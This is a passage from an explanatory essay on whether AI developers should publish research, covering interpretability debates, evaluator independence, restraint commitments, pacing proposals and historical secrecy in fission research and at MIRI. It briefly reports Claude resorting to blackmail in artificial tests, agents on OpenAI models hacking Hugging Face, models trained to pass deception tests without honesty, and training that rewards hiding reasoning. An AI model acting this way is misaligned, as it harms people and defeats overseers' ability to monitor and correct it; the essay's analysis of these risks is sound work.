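He expects safety researchers to share most of their work whatever the general norm is. A general move towards openness would therefore speed up other AI research more than safety research, and leave less time to prepare. This is not a reason to avoid publishing safety work itself, unless the work helps capabilities more than safety.

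He also sees an advantage in a close race, because it makes a small group less likely to control advanced AI. But he doubts that having many AI systems would keep each of them in check. If developers all build on the same published code, their systems may share the same flaw.

### When disclosure helps defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether publication helps people who would misuse AI more than it helps those trying to stop them, leaving aside the speed of progress. They consider whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it, as well as whether defenders have a good remedy and can get people to adopt it.

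Computer security researchers often publish software flaws because publication favours defenders. Attackers can often find a flaw themselves, while programmers can fix it within weeks and send the fix to everyone automatically. AI misuse tends to exploit social habits, which are harder to change. In one case, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive over the phone. People can't easily stop recognizing each other by voice, and a system that detected fake voices might have to monitor everyone's calls. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would, on balance, make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

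Shevlane and Dafoe also describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are capable enough to use a piece of research but would not have discovered it themselves. Scientific insights help the most capable readers, code helps less capable ones, and a trained model's weights help those who can't afford to train it. Shevlane and Dafoe apply the idea to misuse, but it also fits the spread of methods. The H3 team could design and test a new architecture but had not worked out how transformers learn from context, so Anthropic's insight was useful to them even without a model.

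The distinction between easy and hard remedies also applies to safety research. If researchers find a way to make a chatbot give dangerous instructions, a company that runs the model on its own servers can fix the problem for every user before the researchers publish. Nobody can fix every copy of an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

Researchers often justify publishing by arguing that someone else would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this justification because everyone in the field could use it. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make.

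### The 2023 debate on interpretability

In April 2023, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan put the question to other safety researchers in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* They reported that induction heads were a core motivation for two recent capabilities papers, almost certainly those on H3 and Hyena, and that the researchers who wrote them had confirmed this. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of hardly any other capability gains that depended on research into how particular networks work.

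Those who favoured caution expected interpretability to contribute more to capabilities as it improved. Hobbhahn and Chan thought that it had contributed little so far because it was still too primitive to contribute much to anything, and that its value to developers would probably grow with its value for safety. Lucius Bushnaq thought that making AI safe would require understanding a language model well enough to write one by hand, and that someone with that understanding could probably also build a much more capable model. He saw no way to separate safety progress from capabilities progress in advance, just as quantum mechanics does not divide into a part for reactors and a part for bombs.

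The cautious side also pointed out that publication can't be undone and that most machine-learning researchers who read a paper care more about capabilities than safety. If researchers publish a test for deception, a developer may train its models to pass that test without making them honest. A small number of findings probably account for most of the effect of publishing, good or bad, so five harmless papers are weak evidence that a sixth will be harmless.

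One researcher who replied thought it plainly good to publish almost all of this work and considered the risk a low priority. Another argued that because far fewer people work on interpretability than on capabilities, publishing must help safety more in relative terms. Stephen Casper noted that efforts to make networks easier to understand have usually made them perform worse. Neel Nanda, who had co-written the induction-heads paper, was concerned about direct effects like the paper's influence on H3, but thought that trying to predict indirect ones would paralyse the field. He thought people's choice of research mattered more, since work that is too harmful to publish is usually not worth doing.

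Both sides claimed that better understanding would be valuable in itself. Hobbhahn and Chan suggested that a world with efficient and understandable models might be safer than one where developers improve models by trial and error. A critic replied that someone could build an advanced AI from well-understood parts and still not understand the result.

In the H3 case, a finding made for safety reached capabilities researchers quickly, which supports the cautious side on that point. But the case also suggests that the downside of publishing is usually small. The known benefit went to models well behind the frontier, while safety researchers were still building on the finding in 2025. Bushnaq is concerned about a much deeper discovery, and we can't infer from a 2022 case how publishing one would turn out. One participant guessed that publication norms could change the speed of capabilities progress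 by around 10%, but gave no calculation.

### Safety research that stays inside companies

Secrecy also has a downside, because companies withhold safety research as well as capabilities research. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. That spring, former DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times that the company had become wary of releasing papers that might make its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than rival models. In 2024, a critic of Anthropic counted only about five safety papers from its large safety team that year and found no formal commitment to publish such work.

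There are innocent reasons why much of this research goes unpublished. Papers take time to write, many results are too minor to write up, and some, such as new ways to get round a model's safeguards, are dangerous to share. Olah has said that Anthropic weighs the safety benefit of each publication against the risk of speeding up capabilities. Others say Anthropic has too few people with the knowledge and discretion to make that judgement, so some harmless work is never published. The company may also have become more hesitant because capabilities papers have used its interpretability research.

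Other motives are commercial. Business customers will pay for a model that resists manipulation, so a company gains from being the only one that knows how to build it. Publishing test results can also bring bad publicity. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude had resorted to blackmail in artificial tests, and much of the news coverage treated this as a scandal about Claude. Companies that run such tests and keep the results private avoid that attention. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive matters, since they don't know what the companies have held back.

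### What outside evaluators may publish

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies and report on their models' risks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what the evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position towards some of the evaluators.

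To protect their trade secrets, the companies discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone placed in one lab from working in another at the same time. Anthropic replied that its previous evaluators had controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it did not want the right to approve whole reports. It redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it has made major redactions.

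The dispute is hard to settle because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, an evaluator might want to report that a developer trained a model with rewards that encourage it to hide its reasoning. Reporting this would help the public judge the model, but it would also reveal part of the training method.

An investigation earlier in 2026 shows how much evaluators depend on companies' goodwill. After agents running on OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face, two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, went to OpenAI to investigate. They had planned to spend two days there but needed six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report. The investigators said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed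 and praised the access they eventually got. But they acknowledged that they considered the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in future when deciding on wording and redactions.

More than 200 researchers have signed a letter asking that evaluators have independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The voluntary accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September calls for independent evaluation but doesn't say how it should work. Until there are common rules, a company can influence a report without editing it, because the evaluators need its permission to do another evaluation.

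### Tiered disclosure

Several researchers have proposed options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) sets out tiers of openness for releasing model weights, based on how safe a developer has shown the model to be. These tiers would not have covered the induction-heads paper, which released no frontier model.

For research, Hobbhahn and Chan suggest showing risky findings to a few trusted people first and publishing low-risk ones widely. A middle option is to post on a specialist forum, where a larger share of the audience cares about safety than at a conference. Nate Soares wanted a large community that shares its work internally and promises not to use it to advance capabilities. Such a promise would be hard to enforce, since researchers take what they know with them when they change employers. Private circles also tend to exclude newcomers, who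 have the most to learn from published work.

Navaie has worked out the procedure in more detail. His proposal has four levels of disclosure:

| Level | What researchers release |
|---|---|
| Public | Code, evaluation methods and results, and data where the law allows |
| Public with redactions | The same material without sensitive prompts, weights or details of attacks, plus a record of the reasons |
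| Controlled access | Sensitive material, but only to vetted outsiders who try to replicate or break the result |
| Delayed release | The existence of the work and the reasons for delay now, and the material once the risk has fallen |

A committee that includes an independent safety reviewer would decide on each restriction. Its members would record who could misuse the material, how much harm the misuse could do and when to review the decision. They would also sign a public log, and anyone could appeal to a second committee with at least half its members new to the case. More important claims would need stronger evidence, and claims that a company uses to justify deploying a model would need the strongest.

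The public log is the most useful part of this. Outsiders currently don't know what safety work companies have withheld, so they can't object. A log would list each restriction, who approved it and when it should end, without revealing the finding. OpenAI's policy of letting evaluators disclose major redactions already does a little of this.

Navaie tried out his scoring system on eight papers and found fairly good agreement between raters, but no one has tested whether companies would accept the committees or follow their decisions. He recognizes that a company that adopts the rules alone could put itself at a disadvantage.

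His procedure is also better suited to catching misuse than acceleration. He compares AI developers to drug companies, which publish the results of their trials but not how they make the drug. But in interpretability, the result is often the useful part. Anthropic could not have shown that induction heads matter without revealing what they do. A committee that asked who could misuse the finding would probably have approved it for full publication, because the H3 team was designing a more efficient network, which isn't misuse. To catch such cases, the committee would also have to ask who could use the finding to build a better model, and how soon.

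Even then, a delay would have held back safety researchers as much as H3's designers, unless Anthropic had first shared the finding privately with people working on safety.

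## What restraint commitments say about research publication

Navaie's committees would bind only the developers that agreed to them. Developers have already made many restraint commitments, which are promises to limit what they train, deploy, release or publish. The most detailed ones set conditions on models, so a developer might comply and still publish the method behind a model it was holding back. Anthropic and OpenAI have also written about publishing papers, but neither makes a firm promise.

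### Anthropic's policy and the reported assurances

Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it generally did not publish capabilities research, by which it meant work that makes a model better at any sort of task. Its examples were more efficient language models and better reinforcement learning algorithms, so DeepSeek's latent attention and GRPO would both have counted. Anthropic classed RLHF and interpretability separately from capabilities, so the policy left it free to publish both kinds of safety research, though RLHF was used to train ChatGPT and interpretability research informed the H3 architecture.

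The wording describes a habit more than a commitment. "Generally" allows exceptions, and Anthropic didn't explain who would decide on them. Elsewhere in the same essay, it planned to make "externally legible commitments" to develop models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. Outsiders had no similar way to check what it did about papers.

Anthropic had also held back the first Claude in 2022. It wrote in the essay that it had since begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had shrunk. By then, a release would reveal less that was new.

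Several people have reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave them a broader assurance in private. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, came away from talking to Amodei believing that Anthropic had committed to not advancing the frontier. He described this in a post that has since disappeared, but others saw it. The pseudonymous writer Gwern then wrote that he had formed the same impression when he discussed the company's plans with Amodei in late October 2022. A critic of Anthropic later reported that Nishad Singh, a former executive at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and another early investor, had also formed that impression.

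As Gwern understood the policy, Anthropic would spend heavily on scaling and build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research. It would release only its second-best models to the public, and would wait for another company to release something stronger before catching up. Anthropic employees later told one critic that this had never been an explicit commitment, though it might have described the company's priorities at the time. People outside the conversations can't tell whether Amodei overpromised or his listeners read too much into what he said.

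In Gwern's account, the assurance concerned who could use a model, so it would have allowed Anthropic to advance the frontier privately. It did not cover papers, for which Anthropic had a separate policy.

In February 2024, Albergotti reported that Anthropic was still holding back its capabilities findings. In March, the company released Claude 3 Opus, which it said advanced the frontier. Anthropic had therefore stopped waiting for its rivals to release stronger models, if it had ever promised to, but it continued to keep its methods private. Critics of model-only promises worry about the opposite case, in which a company withholds a model but publishes the methods used to train it.

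In November 2026, Amodei still counted on publishing safety research. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that other companies could adopt technical safety innovations once someone had published them, and this was one way Anthropic hoped to start a "Race to the Top". He acknowledged that the strategy works better for the leading company and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Withholding papers does little to slow that kind of acceleration, because it comes from competitors seeing what Anthropic's models can do.

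### OpenAI's Charter and its newer principles

In its 2018 Charter, a statement of how it would pursue artificial general intelligence, OpenAI committed to providing "public goods", which at the time included publishing most of its research. It also wrote that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing, and to make sharing research on safety, policy and standards more important.

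This is a forecast and doesn't oblige OpenAI to withhold anything, including training methods. It also doesn't mention competition, the main reason Ilya Sutskever gave five years later for keeping GPT-4's methods secret.

In its strongest restraint, the Charter promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. The Charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. Assistance would probably include OpenAI's methods, so the clause might require OpenAI to share research with a rival when that research was most powerful. Sharing privately with one project is much more limited than publication, but a rule against disclosing methods would need an exception for it.

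OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June 2026, but by then its chief executive had issued a newer set of principles. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) did not mention publishing research. Altman expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". He also called OpenAI's worry about releasing GPT-2's weights misplaced, though it had led the company to its strategy of releasing models gradually. He drew a lesson only about releasing models, although OpenAI had also published GPT-2's method.

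### Conditions on models

The more detailed commitments set thresholds. A developer tests a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and promises particular safeguards if it finds them. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework and summarized it in a submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. OpenAI needs sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model that scores "High" or further develops one that scores "Critical". A committee of OpenAI's board can also delay a major release until the company has resolved any safety concerns, according to OpenAI (2025).

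Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires more safeguards as models reach specified levels of capability and risk. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" and ties them to safeguards against theft of a model's weights and safeguards on its deployment. In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. They also promised to invest in protecting unreleased weights from hackers and from their own staff.

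Two of these policies depend on what competitors do. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, told the magazine that OpenAI was in effect admitting that none of its safety promises was "carved in stone". Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

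Because of these exceptions, Anthropic and OpenAI could each unintentionally weaken their commitments about models by publishing research. If Anthropic published an important method, its competitors would get closer, and it might lose the lead that its policy now requires for a pause. If OpenAI published one, a careless rival would be more likely to release the kind of system that allows OpenAI to relax its requirements.

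The table groups examples of commitments and proposals by what they restrain. It includes some from 2026 that developers have not yet put into practice.

| What is restrained | Examples |
|---|---|
| Training | OpenAI's safeguards before further development of a "Critical" model; the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks exceed the thresholds |
| Internal use | Google DeepMind's reviews of some large internal deployments; Amodei's proposed speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves |
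| Release | OpenAI's safeguards before deployment of a "High" model; its board committee's power to delay a release |
| Theft or copying | The Seoul promise to protect unreleased weights; Amodei's proposals against model theft and unauthorized distillation |
| Publication | Anthropic's 2023 practice of withholding most capabilities research; OpenAI's 2018 forecast that it would publish less |

### The 2026 calls for pacing

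A threshold policy is about whether one company's model is safe enough. In the summer of 2026, people at several companies began to call for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities improve. Publication matters more for pacing than for a threshold policy because pacing concerns the speed of the whole field.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical tools and governance needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement doesn't limit what anyone trains, releases or publishes. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international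 coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories wanted the ability to slow down if necessary but didn't call for an immediate pause.

They included Jared Kaplan, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling-law paper, and Chris Olah, who has spoken about Anthropic's decisions on what to publish. The group did not all agree about the tools. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI said he didn't know what form they should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, though he preferred planning to panic. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government became involved. A rule about publication would suit that approach, since each company already controls what it publishes.

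OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter. In *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, Gold (2026) also quoted Altman as saying developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt to new capabilities.

Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies should slow the improvement of their models because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He did not want to halt training or technical progress. He proposed three steps:

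1. Each company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so that they could check its training processes as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei also wanted stronger protection against model theft and unauthorized distillation, and restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Rivals can use theft and distillation to learn from a company without its consent. They can also learn from the papers it chooses to publish, so anyone trying to slow the spread of capabilities has reason to consider publication too.

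A limit on the rate of progress could cover publication, depending on whose progress it measures. Suppose an agreement allows each company to improve its best model by only a certain amount each year, and one company publishes a method that lets all the others improve faster. The publisher's model hasn't changed, so the publisher is within its limit. The others would reach their limits sooner, and any developer outside the agreement would gain without restriction. A limit on the field as a whole would include this effect, but someone would have to decide how much of the increase to attribute to the paper.

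Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but described something much narrower. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow, but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. The frontier would then keep advancing inside the companies, and a company could still publish a paper about a model it withheld.

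In November, Amodei outlined five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI systems could build their own successors and regulate the pace of frontier development. He noted that September's voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps similar to embedding evaluators. Evaluators who can see a company's training methods would be well placed to judge whether a paper revealed one.

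### How a developer could keep its promise and publish the recipe

A promise about a model could fail to achieve its purpose. Suppose that in January, Developer A finishes a model that could help people carry out serious cyberattacks. It has promised not to release such a model without safeguards, which will be ready in October. Developer B has made no such promise and would need until the following January to build an equivalent model on its own.

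If A keeps its methods private, the public first gets the capability in October, with A's safeguards. Suppose instead that A publishes its training recipe in January, and B uses it to release its own version in July with no safeguards. A has kept its promise, but the public has the dangerous capability three months sooner.

A promise about training would not necessarily help, because B could continue from A's paper even if A stopped work on the model altogether. Protecting the weights wouldn't help either. A might spend a great deal to prevent theft of the finished model and still publish a method that a well-funded competitor could use to make another.

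DeepMind likewise withheld Chinchilla but published the method, which Meta then used for LLaMA, though there is no sign that DeepMind was trying to get around a commitment. A condition on model release alone would not have covered DeepMind's paper. GPT-2 is a closer match, because OpenAI withheld it in 2019 for fear of misuse. The Brown students released their reproduction while OpenAI was still withholding the largest version.

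A commitment that restricts only model releases still lets a developer publish its training methods. That gap is small if the aim is to keep dangerous models away from criminals, and large if the aim is to slow a race. Few criminals could pay for a frontier training run, so a published method is of little direct use to them. They would have to wait for some developer to use it and then release a model or lose control of one. In a race, the readers who matter are the few companies that can afford the run, and the method could be more useful to them than access to the model.

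### Does commercial secrecy close the gap?

One objection is that no leading company would publish such a recipe. OpenAI left the method out of its GPT-4 report and its o1 announcement, and Google delays or blocks papers that might help competitors. Companies now guard their methods even from the evaluators they invite in. The blogger thezvi observed in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies were not giving evaluators the full employee-like access they had promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

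The reply is largely right about complete training recipes from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. These companies would lose money by giving away the details of their best models, and that probably deters them more than a sentence in a safety policy does.

Some developers' businesses gain from openness. DeepSeek published its reasoning method and many of its efficiency methods because Liang Wenfeng wanted outsiders to build on them. ByteDance, MiniMax and Mistral have also published training methods that others found useful. A leading developer with more chips can use these papers too, so a commitment signed only by the secretive American companies would not affect the progress that comes from them.

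Even companies that guard their capabilities research publish safety papers that help others build better models, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT and Anthropic did with its work on induction heads. They could do this without being careless with their trade secrets, because commercial reviewers ask whether a paper would weaken the company's competitive position, and a paper can speed up the field a good deal without doing that.

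Companies that keep their methods secret can also still publish their results. If OpenAI had promised to withhold o1, it could still have published the model's scores and graphs, as it did before releasing the model. Companies have good commercial reasons to publicize results, which attract customers, investors and staff. Anthropic's stated caution about demonstrations suggests that it recognized the problem in 2023.

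Departing employees are the hardest leak to stop. Anthropic is an example, because several of its founders had worked on the scaling laws and GPT-3 at OpenAI. They would have known how to train a model like GPT-3 even if neither paper had been published. Neither secrecy nor a promise about publication can prevent this, because a company can't withhold what its former employees remember.

Customers and governments also can't rely on a practice that a company has never promised to continue, because the company can drop it when its interests change. Google went from publishing the transformer to reviewing every AI paper for its commercial value in less than six years, and only its interests prevent it from going back. A company might also disclose something for reasons unrelated to profit, as OpenAI did in November 2026 when it published measurements from its pretraining to support proposed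 limits on AI development.

Commercial secrecy also covers too much, because it gives companies a reason to hide safety findings as well. A deliberate rule could be narrower.

### A condition that covers publication

A developer could add something like this to its safety policy:

> For any model that we may develop or release only with safeguards, we will not disclose methods, settings or measurements that would probably help another developer build an equivalent model more than a month sooner. We will still publish what the model can do, what risks we found and how we tested for them. If a safety finding would also help others build more capable models, we will share it first with outside safety researchers and publish it within six months, unless an independent reviewer agrees to a longer delay. We will keep a public log of the papers we delay or withhold.

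The condition is based on the developer's existing thresholds, so it would leave most research unrestricted. A university could publish a better way to train small models. The developer could too, unless it had used the same method in a model that needed safeguards.

The table applies the condition to disclosures from earlier years. It assumes that each developer had adopted the condition and that each disclosure concerned a model that needed safeguards, though most of these models did not need them at the time.

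| Disclosure | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's ratio of model size to text | Withhold | It was worth roughly two to four times as much computation to a rival at Gopher's scale |
| DeepSeek's training stages for R1 | Withhold | They spared others from testing more complicated methods |
| o1's test scores | Publish | They tell the public what the model can do |
| o1's graphs of accuracy against computation | Withhold | They told rivals which investment would pay off |
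| The InstructGPT method | Share first, publish within six months | It made models easier to control and also easier to sell |
| Induction heads | Publish, or share first if a reviewer foresaw the use in H3 | Its use for new architectures was hard to predict |
| A safeguard against dangerous instructions | Publish | Other developers can adopt it |
| An evaluator's finding that training rewarded a model for hiding its reasoning | Publish without the exact settings | The public needs it to judge the risk |

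Publishing the scores is the largest concession, because they show what is possible, and that may be most of what a well-equipped rival needs. But if developers hid the scores, governments would not know how capable the models were, and the case for pacing depends on such evidence. A developer could help rivals less by giving them to governments and evaluators first and to the public some months later.

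Nobody can observe the month in the condition, so someone would have to estimate it. Estimates can differ widely, as Christiano's and Habryka's did for the release of ChatGPT. A reviewer who thought like Christiano would approve most papers that a reviewer who thought like Habryka would stop. A company that judged its own papers would be tempted to reason like Christiano when it wanted publicity and like Habryka when it wanted secrecy. An independent reviewer and a public log would limit this, though the log would have to describe each paper without revealing its main idea.

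The condition would also leave mistakes uncorrected, like the one DeepMind found in OpenAI's published scaling laws. Someone who wants to slow the field might welcome this, but mistaken beliefs about safety could go uncorrected too, which is why the condition favours publishing tests and risks.

The condition would change little for companies that already keep their methods secret, which would mainly have to be more careful with safety papers and product announcements. DeepSeek would have to give up much of its strategy, and a start-up that publishes to attract researchers could lose its best way to recruit them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argued that Amodei's pacing proposals would benefit large incumbents at the expense of newcomers. The complaint is stronger against a shared rule on publication, since the incumbents would be agreeing to keep useful knowledge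 from their smaller competitors. Such an agreement might also break competition law. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

A developer could adopt the condition alone without that difficulty. Its embedded evaluators could compare a draft paper with the training they had seen at the company and judge whether the paper would reveal anything rivals lacked. They would need to see the methods that companies are now most reluctant to show them.

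## Attempts to restrict research publication itself

Scientists have sometimes tried to stop a discovery from spreading by agreeing not to publish it. The best-known attempt began in 1939, when a few physicists feared that Nazi Germany would use their results to build an atomic bomb. More recently, two small AI safety organizations adopted rules for keeping research secret, and a draft treaty would ban some AI research.

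### Fission research in 1939 and 1940

In late 1938, scientists in Germany discovered that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. If each fission released neutrons that split two more nuclei, the number of fissions would double at every step, passing a thousand after ten steps and a million after twenty.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. As the historian Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard urged secrecy as soon as he heard about fission in New York in January 1939. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, thought a chain reaction unlikely and answered, "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that physicists might need to hold back their results, and that he would send a cable if they agreed to. No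 cable came, and in March Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

Fermi and Szilard's groups at Columbia had just found the same thing. Fermi disliked secrecy but accepted the majority's view and asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold their papers. Szilard and his friends then proposed a wider scheme. Physicists outside the dictatorships would still send papers to journals, which would record when they arrived but delay printing them, and laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Niels Bohr agreed, as did leading British physicists, a competing group in Washington and the editor of *Physical Review*.

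Joliot refused in early April. His team believed in open science and feared that others would publish first, which could cost it the money it needed to develop nuclear power. It also doubted that private manuscripts would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union. An American press report had made matters worse by wrongly claiming that the Washington group had already announced the main result. The US government's 1945 history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes the refusal to a letter in *Physical Review* instead, but the French telegram that Weart quotes mentions the press report. After Joliot refused, the Columbia scientists published too.

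On 22 April the French team published an estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Physicists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, which started research programmes. Fission was already public, so the paper accelerated these programmes mainly by showing that the subject was worth funding.

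Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission when war broke out in September 1939, but Americans kept publishing. Szilard held back his own paper on how to build a reactor, and persuaded Louis Turner at Princeton to hold back one predicting the element later named plutonium. In June 1940, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium without realizing its importance for fission.

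The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin win support for a voluntary plan. Journal editors would send papers on fission to his committee, which would let harmless ones through and circulate sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Authors could expect to publish eventually, with the original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. Within a few weeks, and without any government involvement, the committee controlled all American publication on fission.

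### Did secrecy slow Germany?

Historians have argued more about a measurement of graphite than about any other withheld result. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many. Graphite, a form of carbon, was far easier to obtain than the main alternative, heavy water. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Fermi thought it absurd to hide the measurement, but he did so when Columbia's George Pegram asked him to.

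Weart argues that publishing the earlier measurement of carbon's neutron absorption might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German scientists wrongly concluded from later experiments that carbon absorbs too many neutrons, so they gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, but never obtained enough of it.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute that the German decision was a mistake. They recalculated the wartime measurements using modern data. Physicists measure neutron absorption in millibarns, a unit of area that indicates how large a target each nucleus presents.

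| Material | Absorption (millibarns) |
|---|---|
| Pure carbon | 3.2 |
| Graphite in the first American reactor | 4.1 |
| Ordinary American graphite | 5.5 |
| Siemens graphite tested in Germany | 7.7 |

Walther Bothe, who tested the Siemens graphite in January 1941, attributed most of the neutron absorption to the carbon itself. The graphite was unsuitable, but the real cause was boron impurities, which his colleague Wilhelm Hanle identified a few months later. The German army knew about the boron when it reviewed the project in February 1942, and judged it practically impossible to make purer graphite. Germany was also desperately short of coke, which it needed to make both graphite and steel.

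The Americans had nearly given up on graphite too. They succeeded after finding an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania, and the US government gave their orders the highest wartime priority.

If Fermi had published his figure, the Germans would have known before Bothe's experiment that carbon was suitable and that they needed to remove the impurities. But Hanle told them much the same thing within a year, and they still lacked the coke, so hiding the figure probably slowed Germany very little. But Park and colleagues' argument applies only to graphite. Turner's paper described an easier route to a bomb than separating uranium, so withholding it may have mattered more. Weart points out that British and Soviet scientists paid little attention to carbon at first, so they might have gained more than the Germans from Fermi's result.

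A halt in publication can also reveal that secret work is under way. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He inferred that the United States was working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

### MIRI's nondisclosure policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, was an early centre of research on keeping very capable AI under control. In November 2018 its director, Nate Soares, announced in MIRI's *2018 Update* that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

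Soares was unsure what kind of discovery MIRI would make, and illustrated two possibilities with examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound, so users know how large the error could be. It makes computers more reliable but no faster, so MIRI could safely publish a discovery like that. Probability theory was central to the development of machine learning, though it can't recognize a picture of a cat by itself. A discovery of that kind might help safety researchers but also speed up dangerous AI, perhaps years later.

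He also thought secrecy would help MIRI's researchers think. Some of them had been avoiding ideas that might be dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed not to share anything. Under the new policy, they could tell colleagues about an idea and decide later whether it was safe to publish. They would also spend less time writing up half-formed ideas that few outsiders used.

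Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers and raise money, get less criticism from outsiders, and give less help to others working on the same problems. He still predicted that the policy would speed up MIRI's research overall.

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, he wrote that the secret project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He didn't know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. MIRI still kept most of its other research unpublished by default. The organization later made policy and communications its main focus.

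The lack of outside criticism may have contributed to the failure, but Soares did not list it as a cause, and outsiders have too little information to judge. *A Quick List of Some Problems in AI Alignment as a Field*, a critical forum post, says nobody really knows what MIRI tried in some research areas or why it failed. Other researchers may therefore repeat its mistakes. When MIRI announced the policy, Axios reported in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that Jack Clark of OpenAI thought it would at least provide evidence about the consequences of secrecy. It has provided some evidence that secrecy can be hard on researchers. Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he felt somewhat burned out on highly secretive work after his time at MIRI. He still thought some research should be secret, but found it hard to see how secretive work could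 improve the future.

Funding turned out to be less of a problem, because a few donors who trusted MIRI's researchers could keep it going without seeing most of the results. MIRI spent about $7.4 million in 2020 and received $4.38 million that year from a single funder, Open Philanthropy.

### Conjecture's policy on hazardous information

Connor Leahy, who as a student withheld his reproduction of GPT-2, later co-founded the AI safety company Conjecture. In July 2022, Conjecture published its *Internal Infohazard Policy*, which covers information that could speed up the development of AI as capable as people.

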